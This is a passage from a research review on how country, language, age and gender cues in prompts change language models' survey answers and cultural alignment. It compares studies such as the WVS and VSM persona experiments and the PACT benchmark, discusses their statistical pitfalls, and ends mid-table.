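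One study compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. Among the Gemma models, those that scored better on language tests were also more closely aligned in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Among the OpenAI models, this held only in English. There was no detectable relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more skilled models were less aligned. Each family had only three models, so adding another could easily change these trends. Even the best alignment scores were only about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

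Danish and Dutch are useful here because each is spoken mainly in one country. Danish prompts should produce Danish opinions if models learn opinions from text in that language, and American opinions if they learn them from post-training, which relies mostly on English. The results fall in between. When prompted in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion. Three were closer to American opinion in Danish, and none were in Portuguese.

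A model's self-consistency predicted its cultural alignment better than its language skill did. When Rystrøm and colleagues repeated a topic with different wording, the models' simulated surveys agreed with one another less than repeated samples of real respondents do. The link between consistency and alignment is partly arithmetic, since answers that vary at random cannot correlate strongly with anything. Some of the apparent progress in cultural alignment between model generations may therefore just be steadier answers.

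Switching the language alone still brings little or no gain in newer models, though they are far more fluent than these older ones. In Wedgwood and colleagues' results for 2026, the gain lies between −0.034 and 0.012. This suggests that the older models' weaker fluency was not the main obstacle.

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this either. GPT-5.4 could predict many of Jordanians' answers when asked to, but did not use that knowledge when the question was only written in Arabic. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues describe the same pattern outside opinion surveys. Models often gave English-centred responses even when writing in other languages, but adapted them much better when the prompt stated the cultural context. The paper calls this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap.

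### The pull towards four countries

Naming a nationality in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to that country's, but they often still match another country's best. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study, the answers of all ten models were closer to those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan than to those of the other seven countries, and this mostly remained true when the prompt named one of those seven.

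India is the clearest case. When an English prompt asked for the answers of an Indian person, the models' answers correlated 0.20 with those of Indian respondents, 0.67 with those of Germans and 0.72 with those of Americans. Asking for an *Arab* person's answers instead raised the correlation with Indians to 0.57. The Arab prompt was the only one that reliably moved the models' answers away from the four favoured countries, but those answers still matched Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) better than Egyptians (0.48), the group they were supposed to match. The Egyptian figure is based on fewer questions because the survey there left out four on sex and sexuality. Even so, the models' answers seem to reflect a generic religious, traditional society, which fitted several countries about equally well.

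Japan fits with the other three countries because Japanese respondents answered these particular questions much as Germans, Americans and the Dutch did. Language support doesn't explain the grouping. Of the 11 languages, Llama 3.1 officially supported only English, German, Hindi and Portuguese, yet its answers were much closer to those of the Netherlands and Japan than to those of India and Brazil.

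The models' answers vary between countries, but less than people's do. On the ten questions about whether something can be justified, the range from the lowest country to the highest was generally two to four times narrower in the models. Turkish respondents rated the justifiability of homosexuality 2.08 out of 10 on average, while the models averaged 7.87 over all the prompts aimed at Turkey. For the Netherlands, the figures were 9.03 and 9.98. The models therefore placed Turkey below the Netherlands, which is enough to produce a good correlation between countries, even though their rating for Turkey was almost six points too high.

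### Prompts that a program writes

All these studies used short, handwritten cues, so better wording might have a larger effect. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for such wording. They repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The handwritten cue was a single sentence, "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name.

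For the optimised version, a second language model proposed many alternative instructions. The program tried each one on a set of countries, measured how far the target model's answers lay from each country's point on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and kept the instruction with the lowest average distance. To check that the chosen wording also worked for other countries, the researchers tuned it on 80% of the countries and tested it on the remaining 20%, repeating this until every country had been in the test group. The table gives average distances in map units, and the optimised results come from the optimiser that did best overall.

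| Model | No country | Handwritten cue | Optimised cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Compared with the handwritten sentence, optimising the prompt cut the remaining distance by 59% for Llama 4 and by 19% to 25% for Gemma and the two gpt-oss models, but increased it by 39% for Llama 3.3. In these tests, gpt-oss-120b proposed the instructions. When a very small Llama model proposed them instead, the same optimiser produced worse prompts than the handwritten one for Gemma and gpt-oss-20b.

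The gains were as uneven across countries as in the other studies. With the optimised prompt, gpt-oss-120b came 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States. Gains were large for many African, Asian, Latin American and Orthodox European countries, and small for several Western ones. Eren and colleagues also report that the models' answers remained far from some countries, and that some optimised prompts improved the average while worsening alignment with particular countries, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

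A more basic reason for caution is that the prompts were tested on new countries but with the same ten questions used to optimise them. An instruction that steers those ten answers towards a point on a map may not improve answers to the other couple of hundred questions in the WVS, let alone a conversation about raising children. Eren and colleagues make a similar point and suggest testing the prompts on tasks such as summarising policy documents.

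### Whether a mentioned country should change the answer

A persona or third-person prompt makes it clear what the user wants, so answers closer to the survey results are better. But a user who writes "I am from Egypt" and then asks a question has not requested an Egyptian answer, so it is less clear whether the answer should change.

Naming a country should sometimes change a model's answer. Wedgwood and colleagues give the example of a 20-year-old woman in the United States who asks whether she is old enough to drive. The correct answer depends on where she lives, so a model that ignored the country would be less useful. The same is true of advice about tipping or what to wear to a funeral.

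A user's nationality is a poor guide to their opinions on questions such as whether divorce can be justified, because people within a country disagree, and those who put such questions to a chatbot may not be typical of it. A model that switches to the national average is guessing at the user's opinion and then agreeing with the guess. It's also hard to see why a model's own view on divorce should depend on who is asking.

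The counterargument is that the default isn't neutral either. A model that gives everyone the same answer gives roughly the answer a Dutch or Finnish person would give, which may be a worse guess for a user in Amman than the Jordanian average. This seems a better argument for changing the default, or for having the model describe the range of opinion, than for varying the answer by the user's nationality. But giving everyone the same answer is also a choice about whose values to express. Wedgwood and colleagues take no side, and stress that a positive gain means only that an answer is closer to the survey, not that it is morally better.

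Current models satisfy neither position. With a user cue, answers moved by 0.150 to 0.169, which is too much for anyone who thinks they should stay the same, even if translation accounts for a large part of the movement. The gain was at most 0.038, which is little use to anyone who wants the model to adapt. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn reach a similar conclusion about language, finding that models' answers vary enough between languages to be inconsistent, but not in ways that reflect the people who speak them. A user who wants to know what Egyptians think is better off asking that directly, since this request brings the answers of three of the four models closest to the survey.

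## What age and gender cues change

A model that predicts the average Jordanian's answers well can still be wrong about older Jordanians or Jordanian women. Stating an age or gender in the prompt might correct this. Such a cue can change the average answer, the spread of answers and, where a question has a right answer, the model's accuracy. These need to be measured separately because one can change while the others stay the same.

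### Whose answers the defaults resemble

As with countries, a cue can help only if the default answers differ from the group's. In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) compared the default answers of six models, none of them current, with those of different age groups. They used 249 WVS questions in thirteen categories, such as religion, security and ethics, and divided respondents from 62 countries into six age groups, from 18–24 to 65 and over. For each category, they reduced the answers to three coordinates with principal component analysis, measured each model's distance from each age group in a country, and ranked the groups from nearest to furthest.

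In the United States and China, the youngest groups were nearest to the models' answers in most categories, with exceptions such as happiness and well-being. The pattern was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria. Even in the United States, the trend with age for GPT-3.5-turbo was significant at the lenient 10% level in only six of the thirteen categories. The ranks also don't show how large the distances are, so a model can be far from every age group and still count as leaning young. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to show which way the models lean.

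*SocioBench* (2025) uses a different measure, how often models match survey respondents' answers, and its results give little sign that models do worse for older people. On citizenship questions, GPT-4o matched 44% of answers from 18–25-year-olds and 46% from people over 65.

The lean is also weak for gender. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' WVS answers were slightly closer to women's than to men's when no gender was stated. For one model, Qwen, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. On abortion, the models were more permissive than the world average and differed from men the most.

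### Stating an age

Liu and colleagues also told GPT-3.5-turbo to suppose that it came from a given country and age group. For the United States, this didn't improve its answers in eight of the thirteen categories. It did help with a question about radio news, where the model reported more listening for older groups, as older Americans do. But the added sentence named both country and age, so the test can't isolate the effect of age.

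Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, isolated the age cue in newer models by comparing two prompts that were identical except for one sentence stating the respondent's age group. The models answered three questions about how often they lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated, which together give a score from 3 to 9. The human answers came from 1,720 people in a 2022 European survey.

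In all four countries, 18–34-year-olds were lonelier on average than people aged 65 or over. The table shows the older group's average minus the younger group's, so a negative number means the younger group was lonelier.

| Country | People surveyed | Mistral Small 4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | 0.93 | −0.93 | −0.23 |
| Italy | −0.89 | 1.23 | −0.86 | 0.65 |
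| Poland | −1.10 | 1.37 | −0.63 | 0.39 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | 0.03 | −0.74 | −0.47 |

Mistral's and Terra's errors were mainly on the older personas, whose scores were 0.6 to 2.0 points too high. This fits the stereotype of the lonely pensioner, though Li and colleagues point out that their design can't establish the cause.

A model can get the gap between two age groups nearly right while being wrong about both groups. DeepSeek's French personas averaged 4.34 when young and 3.40 when old, a gap of 0.94 points. Real French people averaged 5.05 and 4.06, a gap of 0.99, so both of DeepSeek's averages were about 0.7 points too low.

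Adding an age to the prompt moved the group averages closer to the survey in five of the twelve combinations of model and country, and further away in six. DeepSeek's averages moved closer in every country, Mistral's moved further away in every country (though hardly at all in Sweden), and Terra's results were mixed.

Terra was much more accurate when Li and colleagues asked it to estimate how scores are distributed in an age group than when it adopted a persona. Its estimated averages for older people were within about 0.1 points of the survey's in all four countries. Most models were also more accurate when predicting answers than when adopting a persona if the cue was a country. The same seems to hold for age, although asking for a distribution also changed the format of the answer. The models may also have learned the survey's results in training, since the survey is older than they are.

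The results also depend on wording. Li and colleagues used three slightly different introductions, and Terra's gap for Sweden ranged from −1.70 with one to +0.90 with another. A study that used only one introduction could have found a gap in either direction.

### An age effect that models share with each other

Similar errors appear when models judge images. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to answer as a young, middle-aged or older adult and rate how pleasant 900 images were on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 822 people of different ages.

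When the prompt gave no age, the models' ratings correlated closely with the human averages (median 0.89). Sixteen of the 17 models gave lower ratings on average with an older persona than with a young one, by up to 0.23 points. The models' predictions of which images an older person would like less were also somewhat similar, with an average correlation of 0.43 between pairs of models.

The models' age effects did not match those of people. Ridoy and colleagues adjusted for how pleasant each image is overall, since that alone predicts much of the human age difference. After this adjustment, a model's age effects correlated with the human ones at 0.09 at most, while noise in the human data would have allowed about 0.6. The clearest failure was on 54 images that people found pleasant but that the collection marks as sensitive. Models rated these 0.85 points lower with an older persona than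 with a young one, but older participants rated them 0.44 points higher than younger participants did. Only 41 participants were 60 or over, so the size of the human difference is uncertain.

Even an accurate age cue may not help. The people who rated a second collection of images were 24 years old on average. Telling six models to answer as a young adult changed the emotion they named for 9–18% of the images, but did not clearly improve any model's predictions of the ratings.

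### When age makes almost no difference

An age cue may barely change the answers to moral questions. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is defrauding a health insurer. The physician either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, the authorities or a newspaper. Answering as Germans of varying age, gender and student status, the models rated the physician's motives and character from 1 to 6.

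A 15.7-year difference in the persona's age changed the motive ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. The largest change was in Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, while GPT-4o's ratings changed by at most 0.04. What the physician did in the story mattered far more, since GPT-4o rated the physician's sense of duty 3.62 points higher on average if the physician reported the fraud. Wu and Dreher say gender also made little difference, but do not give separate figures for it.

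The 15.7 years is the difference between the average ages of two groups of human participants, about 34 and 49, so this isn't a comparison of young and old people. If the effect grows steadily with age, a 70-year-old persona would differ from a 25-year-old one by up to 0.63 points in Llama and about 0.11 in GPT-4o. This calculation would not show an effect that rises in middle age and then falls.

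It is also unclear whether the models' answers should have changed more. The published human data do not include individual ages, so Wu and Dreher could not compare the models with a human age effect. The older group rated the duty motive 0.34 points lower than the younger one, but the two groups also differed in how researchers recruited them and how they heard the story.

### The right average with almost no spread

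A model's average answer can also be close to the real average when its individual answers are unrealistic. In *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, Geng, He and Trotta (2024) simulated part of the European Social Survey with several models that are now old. Each prompt gave the gender, birth year and country of a real participant. When they asked GPT-3.5 whether the government should reduce differences in income, its average for women was close to the real one, but the simulated women gave almost identical answers. Geng and colleagues interpret this as a form of gender bias, in which the model's answers for women are more stereotyped.

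An invented example shows how much an average can hide.

| Answer | Women surveyed | Simulated women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (agree strongly) | 35% | 0% |
| 2 (agree) | 40% | 100% |
| 3 (neither) | 15% | 0% |
| 4 (disagree) | 10% | 0% |
| 5 (disagree strongly) | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The averages are equal, yet 60% of the simulated women would have to change their answer to match the survey. Geng and colleagues designed an index that detects this mismatch. It compares the simulated and survey percentages for each answer, then divides the sum of the smaller percentages (40 here) by the sum of the larger ones (160). The result is 0.25, and a perfect match would be 1.

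Part of the problem is that the prompt contains so little information. Two Italian women born in 1980 get the same prompt, so only chance can make their simulated answers differ. When Geng and colleagues added each participant's occupation, the index improved in 25 of 36 combinations of question and country, and the average moved closer to the survey in 22. Llama 2 7B, however, did not have the same trouble with women. It was further from the survey on the income question, but its results for men and women were similar.

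Newer models can also give answers that hardly vary between personas. In one version of Wu and Dreher's story, the physician reports the fraud within the hospital. For this version, all 200 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's personas gave the maximum rating of 6 on all three questions about duty. Human averages were 5.62 in one group and 5.09 in the other. When every persona gives the same rating, no age or gender effect can appear, which may partly explain why the effects in that study were so small.

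### Questions with right answers

For some questions, a persona's age or gender should make no difference. Whether a guest in Japan should take off their shoes, for example, depends on Japanese custom. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'*, used this idea to test 36 personas in four models that are now outdated. In one of their two datasets, the models read about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and judged whether a character's behaviour was socially acceptable there. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

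| Model | Young person | Old person | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5 | 46.9 | 46.7 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58.5 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 53.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.5 | 21.6 | 39.2 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 57.7 |

Age made little difference except in Mistral. The woman persona did better in three models and slightly worse in GPT-4o mini, but in the second dataset it did better in two models and worse in two. The tendency described in the paper's title is therefore limited to particular models and particular questions.

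Mistral's large gaps are hard to interpret. With no persona, it scored only 12% on the second dataset, where every answer is yes or no and guessing would normally do far better. It probably often failed to give a usable answer. If so, the persona may have changed how well it followed instructions rather than what it could recall about manners.

In GPT-4o mini, non-binary and transgender personas had a larger effect than "man" or "woman". The model's accuracy on the stories was 58.0% with no persona, 54.2% with a non-binary persona, and about 51% with a transgender man or woman persona. The customs in the stories were the same each time, so these drops in accuracy are errors.

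On other tasks, people's accuracy changes with age, and a faithful simulation would have to reproduce that. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,667 adults who judged whether portraits were real photographs or made by AI. People in their twenties were right about 88% of the time, and people in their sixties about 66%. A model that did equally well with a young and an old persona would suit someone trying to spot fake portraits, but it would mislead a researcher simulating how often older people are fooled.

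### When a woman's name implies a younger applicant

A gender cue can also change the age that a model assumes. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025) examined almost 1.4 million online pictures and videos, taken from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites, and found that the women shown tended to look younger than the men, both in occupations and in other social roles. The US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Nine language models also associated women with youth. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the more strongly a role such as "intern" or "chairman" was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87.

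In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues then asked GPT-4o mini to write 34,560 résumés, 20 for each combination of 54 occupations and 32 names. The 16 female and 16 male names came from an earlier study by Armstrong and colleagues, who had matched them for popularity, ethnicity and the age people associate with them. Guilbeault and colleagues asked for a date of birth on each résumé but did not supply one, so the model had to generate the applicant's age.

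Applicants given female names were 1.6 years younger than those given male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience. Female names lowered the applicant's age and male names raised it, compared with résumés without a name.

The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and men gained about 0.04 points more per year of age than women, or a little over one point more across 30 years. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. The effect is small on a 100-point scale, but it could change who comes first if an employer ranks applicants by score.

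This also affects tests of gender cues. If a prompt says "a woman" or "a man" and gives no age, the model may answer as people of slightly different ages. Stating the same age in both prompts would prevent this. For opinions, the error is probably negligible, because even at the largest rate Wu and Dreher measured, an age difference of 1.6 years would move a rating by only about 0.02 points on their six-point scale.

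## Country effects compared with age and gender effects

Anyone who simulates survey respondents, or who wants to know which details about a user change a chatbot's answers, needs to compare the effects of different cues on the same questions. An age cue that moves a moral rating by only a tenth of a point might still move it as much as a country cue does. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison and got different results. In one, country changed the answers about eight times as much as age did. In the other, age changed them about as much as nationality did.

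### Following a custom or making an exception

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave language models thousands of dilemmas in which a personal preference conflicts with a local custom. For example, a guest at a house in Japan would rather keep their shoes on, but the host expects guests to take them off. The researchers counted how often the models chose to allow the preference rather than follow the custom.

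The PACT benchmark starts from 6,640 social situations in two earlier collections of customs from around the world. Each situation has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, such as a host or colleague, and is set in the receiver's country. For each custom, GPT-4o wrote a conflicting preference for the actor. At an Indian dinner, for example, guests wait for the host to begin, but the actor prefers to eat while the food is hot. Four people checked a sample of 200 items and found 96% of the preferences plausible.

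Each situation appears in 48 versions, for a total of 318,720 instances. The actor comes from the receiver's country, a nearby country or a distant one, and each person is younger or older and female or male. The researchers also varied whether the actor, the receiver or both want the exception.

The study tested GPT-5.4-mini and five small open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. According to the paper's summary, the models' choices shifted by 7.8 percentage points with country, 1 point with age and 0.7 points with gender, but these figures are not all the same kind of number.

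The age and gender figures each compare two groups. Models allowed the preference 1.38 points more often for younger actors than for older ones, and 0.50 points more often when the receiver was younger. These differences average 0.94, close to the published 1. For women compared with men, the differences were 0.83 and 0.43, averaging 0.63, close to the published 0.7. The paper gives no formula for the country figure of 7.8. On the project page, Borah and colleagues call it a "country/context spread" and label the other two figures as average effects. A spread over more than a hundred countries is not comparable with a difference between two groups.

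The table puts every factor on one scale, using the larger of the two collections and the five open-weight models. The last column is the standard deviation of the groups' rates, which shows how far a typical group lies from the overall rate of 14.7%. For two equal groups, this is half the gap between their rates. For the other factors, it is Cramér's V, a measure of association that the paper reports, multiplied by √(0.147 × 0.853), or 35.4 points.

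| Factor | Same situations in every group? | Lowest and highest rate | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | 0.8% and 34.2% | 12.5 points |
| Receiver's country | No | 2.7% and 35.2% | 4.3 points |
| Actor from the same, a nearby or a distant country | Yes | 12.2% and 16.7% | 1.9 points |
| Actor's age | Yes | 14.0% and 15.4% | 0.7 points |
| Actor's gender | Yes | 14.3% and 15.1% | 0.4 points |

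On this scale, the receiver's country matters about six times as much as the actor's age. But the comparison is still not fair, because each situation belongs to one country, so changing the receiver's country also changes the custom, the preference and what is at stake. For example, one situation is about entering a sauna in Finland without a swimsuit, and another is about covering one's hair in Afghanistan. A country could have a low rate just because its situations are about religion rather than tipping. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that the country differences partly reflect which kinds of customs the benchmark contains for each country. Age and gender don't have this problem, because they vary within the same situation.

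The actor's country also varies within a situation, so it gives the cleaner test. Models were least willing to make an exception when the actor was a local, and the largest gap between the three groups was 4.5 points. This is about three times the gap for age, rather than eight times. The 4.5-point gap mostly measures whether the actor is a foreigner, not which country they come from. The paper reports that models gave Western actors more leeway than Middle Eastern or South Asian actors in the same setting, but it gives no figure comparable to those for age and gender.

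The model used and who wanted the exception both affected the answers more than any country, age or gender cue did. In larger versions of the open-weight models, the rate rose from 1.9% when only the actor wanted the exception to 26.2% when both people did.

The effects also vary between models, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.1 8B allowed the preference more often for younger actors, by 4.3 percentage points in one collection and 5.3 in the other. In the first collection, it also allowed the preference about 2.7 points more often for women than for men. Mistral 7B allowed the preference less than 1% of the time, so cues could hardly lower its rate, and its near-zero effects reduce the average effect of every cue.

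### People facing the same dilemmas

Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 of the situations. Each person judged seven situations, saying for each what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. That would yield 2,800 judgments, but the researchers report 4,098 valid ones, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

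The paper used a regression to test what predicted the answers, removing one factor at a time and measuring the rise in deviance, where higher deviance means a worse fit. For personal choices, removing the country in the scenario raised the deviance by 67.4. Removing the participant's own country raised it by 18.5, and removing the distance between the two countries raised it by 8.7. The paper therefore names the scenario's country as the strongest predictor.

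This ranking depends partly on how many categories each factor has. Removing a factor that has no effect still worsens the fit slightly, on average by the number of estimates the factor adds to the regression. The published p-values imply 16 estimates for the scenario's country, 3 for the participant's country and 2 for the distance. Dividing each factor's increase in misfit by its number of estimates gives 4.2, 6.2 and 4.3, compared with about 1 expected by chance. For judgments of what is appropriate, the figures are 3.3, 7.6 and 3.3. Per estimate, the participant's country therefore predicted more than the scenario's. It is also more like a country cue, because it describes the person answering rather than the custom.

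Removing the participants' or the receivers' demographics from the regression changed the deviance by 0.00, but this doesn't show that age and gender separately had no effect. Chance alone should have produced some change, and an exact zero usually means that another term in the regression already carries the same information. Here it was probably the term for combinations of participant and receiver demographics, which stayed in. Removing that term made little difference, which suggests that the combinations mattered little.

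The participants followed the custom in 66.0% of personal choices about their own country, 74.5% about nearby countries and 79.3% about distant ones. The models tended to do the opposite, making the fewest exceptions for locals. The tasks differed, since people imagined themselves in the situation while the models judged an actor. Still, a model that predicts strict conformity from locals and allows exceptions for foreigners would be wrong about how these participants said they would behave.

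The researchers then gave the models the same survey, with and without a persona that stated the participant's country and demographics. The persona's country had a detectable effect on the models' answers about what they would do, but not on their answers about what was appropriate. Adding personas didn't reliably bring the answers closer to the participants'. The average gap between the model's and the participants' rates fell from 0.278 to 0.217 for OLMo and from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen, but rose from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek.

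### Where age counts as much as nationality

Asseri and Asseri got a very different result with JEV, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. Their 12 Saudi and 12 American personas named the country alone or added an age group, a gender or both. They asked each of the 24 VSM questions in two languages, with each persona and with none, which made 1,200 prompts. They sent each prompt 30 times in each of eight request formats and collected 288,000 answers. Because repeated answers were nearly identical, the strength of the evidence depends on the 12 matched pairs rather than the total number of answers.

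The table shows differences in VSM points for the main format. The country differences come from the English prompts, while the age and gender differences are averages across the English and Arabic prompts.

| Dimension | Saudi minus American | Elder minus young Saudi | Female minus male Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +36.8 | +27.4 | not given |
| Individualism | −73.6 | −57.6 | +19.0 |
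| Masculinity | +9.6 | −87.7 | −16.7 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +15.5 | +32.9 | not given |
| Long-term orientation | −33.0 | not given | not given |
| Indulgence | −43.2 | −49.6 | −20.2 |

On individualism, the age gap is about three-quarters of the national gap. The two gaps are closer when both cover the same two languages, because the national gap was only 54.1 points in Arabic, which lowers its average to 63.9. American personas showed similar age differences.

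Treating the six dimensions as coordinates lets us measure the effect of each cue as a single distance. The Saudi and American profiles are 100 points apart in English and 73 in Arabic. The five published age differences alone give a distance of about 124 points, so age changed the profile at least as much as nationality did. The three published gender differences give a distance of 32 points for Saudi personas and 14 for American ones.

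Much of the age effect comes from the masculinity dimension, on which Hofstede's scores for Saudi Arabia and the United States hardly differ. Over the other four dimensions in the age column, the distance is 87 points for age and 94 for nationality. The masculinity score falls when recognition for good performance and chances of promotion matter less relative to pleasant colleagues and a desirable place to live. Asseri and Asseri don't break the age effect down by question, but an older persona's answers would lower this score if they gave promotion little importance, even with no change in views about men and women.

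Ten of the 24 questions are about an ideal job, and what people want from a job plausibly changes over their career. This gives age more influence than it would have on a questionnaire less focused on work. However, the VSM is designed to compare countries, which should give nationality more influence too.

Differences also look large in VSM points because the formulas multiply changes in the answers by 25 to 40. The 57.6-point age gap in individualism equals a total of 1.6 steps on the five-point answer scale across four questions, and the 73.6-point national gap equals 2.1 steps. Making a Saudi persona old instead of young raised its power distance score and lowered its individualism score in all eight request formats that Asseri and Asseri used.

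### How the choice of statistic changes the ranking

The studies disagree partly because they summarise country effects differently. Suppose a model allows a preference 30% of the time overall, with the following invented rates for eight countries, two age groups and two genders.

| Cue | Rates (%) | Range | Mean deviation from 30% | Average difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20, 28, 29, 30, 30, 31, 32, 40 | 20 | 3.25 | 5.9 |
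| Age | 25 (older), 35 (younger) | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Gender | 28 (men), 32 (women) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Country has the largest effect by range, but it comes second to age by mean deviation because most of the countries are close to the average. The ranking also depends on which countries a study compares, even if the model's behaviour is the same. Comparing only the countries at 29% and 31% would give a difference of 2 points and rank country last, behind gender, while comparing those at 20% and 40% would give a difference of 20 points and rank country first.

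Ranges have a further problem, which is that they grow with the number of groups even if the cue does nothing. Suppose that all groups have the same true rate and each measured rate is off by a random, normally distributed error. The standard error is the typical size of this error. The gap between two groups then averages 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard errors. With more groups, it becomes likelier that at least one is far too high and another far too low. For *n* groups, the expected range in standard errors is

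∫ [1 − Φ(x)ⁿ − (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ] dx

over all values of x, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 75 groups, the number of countries in PACT's smaller collection, this is about 4.8. A range over 75 countries would therefore be more than four times as large as an age gap even if neither cue had any effect. The difference is larger still if each country has fewer prompts than each age group, since its standard error is then higher.

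Other statistics are less sensitive to the number of groups. By chance alone, the mean deviation is about 0.56 standard errors for two groups and 0.79 for 75. The average difference across all pairs of groups is 1.13 standard errors for any number of groups. It is also easy to interpret as the change to expect from replacing one country, age or gender with another. In the invented example, it is 10 points for age, 5.9 for country and 4 for gender.

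The chance variation relevant to PACT's country effect comes from the choice of situations. The larger collection has 4,007 situations for 149 countries, or about 27 per country. The paper doesn't report how much the rates vary between situations from the same country. If the standard deviation were 15 points, a country's average would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, and chance alone would produce a range of about 15 points across countries, nearly half of the 32.5 observed. Removing this chance variation would reduce the typical deviation from 4.3 points to about 3.2, which is still more than four times the figure for age.

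Statistics therefore can't explain the whole disagreement. Asseri and Asseri compared two countries whose published scores are far apart. Two neighbouring countries might have differed much less than young and elder personas did. The questions also differ. PACT's questions are about how binding a particular country's custom is, which makes the country relevant by design, while the VSM's are mostly about the respondent's own wishes and feelings.

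The form of the answer could also matter. JEV's probabilities show even small changes in an answer, but PACT recorded only which of two options a model chose. If a model goes from 95% sure of the custom to 80% sure, it will usually still choose the custom, so the age or country that caused the change will have little effect on the recorded choices. Nobody has put both sets of questions to the same models, so the evidence can't separate these explanations.

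### Replies to people who describe their feelings

A third study tested all the cues on the same texts, so their effects can be compared directly. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, gave four models, none of them current, 300 short accounts of emotional experiences. The user first stated who they were, for instance someone of "0-17 age category, Protestant Europe culture and male gender", and the model then had to name the emotion or write a reply. This is a user cue, though few real users would write it.

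The cultures were the eight zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map rather than countries. Combining them with six age groups and four genders, with the option of leaving out any of the three attributes, gave 315 personas. An automatic method scored the replies from 0 to 2 on several aspects of empathy, including exploration, which is how far a reply goes into feelings and experiences the user has not mentioned.

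The table summarises the exploration results for users who stated only one attribute. The first results column gives the average shift across all groups, and the second gives the average difference between two groups. Each cell lists the values for culture, age and gender, in that order.

| Model | Average shift | Average difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.40 / 0.09 / 0.02 | 0.24 / 0.11 / 0.02 |
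| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 / 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.10 / 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 / 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.10 / 0.31 / 0.22 | 0.11 / 0.05 / 0.04 |

In Llama, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, culture had the largest effect on both measures. Gemini's results depend on the measure. Stating any age made its replies explore more, by 0.21 to 0.34 points, but its replies to users under 18 and users over 55 differed by only 0.01. Gemini's replies differed more between cultural zones, although stating a zone changed them less on average than stating an age did.

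PACT's age and gender figures and the comparisons of JEV's personas measure only the difference between groups, so they cannot show whether mentioning an age at all changes the answers. The difference between groups is the right measure of whether a chatbot treats old and young users differently, but finding out what happens when users reveal their age requires measuring the shift from the answers it gives when no age is mentioned.

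The ranking also depends on what the model is asked to do. Malik and colleagues had the models name the emotion in each account, then converted the word into intensities from 0 to 1 for eight basic emotions. For anger, culture and age each changed the intensity by about 0.01 on average in Llama, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek. Gender had a larger effect than either in DeepSeek and Gemini, at about 0.02. These results are less reliable than those for the replies, because the models named the writer's reported emotion in fewer than a fifth of cases.

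The wording probably increased the effect of culture on the replies. "Confucian" is a much stronger hint than a mention of living in Seoul, and the words most typical of Llama's replies to these users included "filial" and "piety". A country name might have had less influence. But country outweighed age and gender in Geng and colleagues' simulation of the European Social Survey, where the prompts just stated all three.

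### When the description gets longer

Researchers often add age and gender to a country persona to make it more realistic. In JEV, this reduced the difference between the countries. Asseri and Asseri compared the Saudi–American difference in the answers with the difference in Hofstede's published scores. They measured how far the answer difference extended in the direction of the Hofstede difference, as a percentage of the Hofstede difference's size. At 100%, the answers differ by the full published amount in that direction, though they may also differ in other ways.

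| Persona | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
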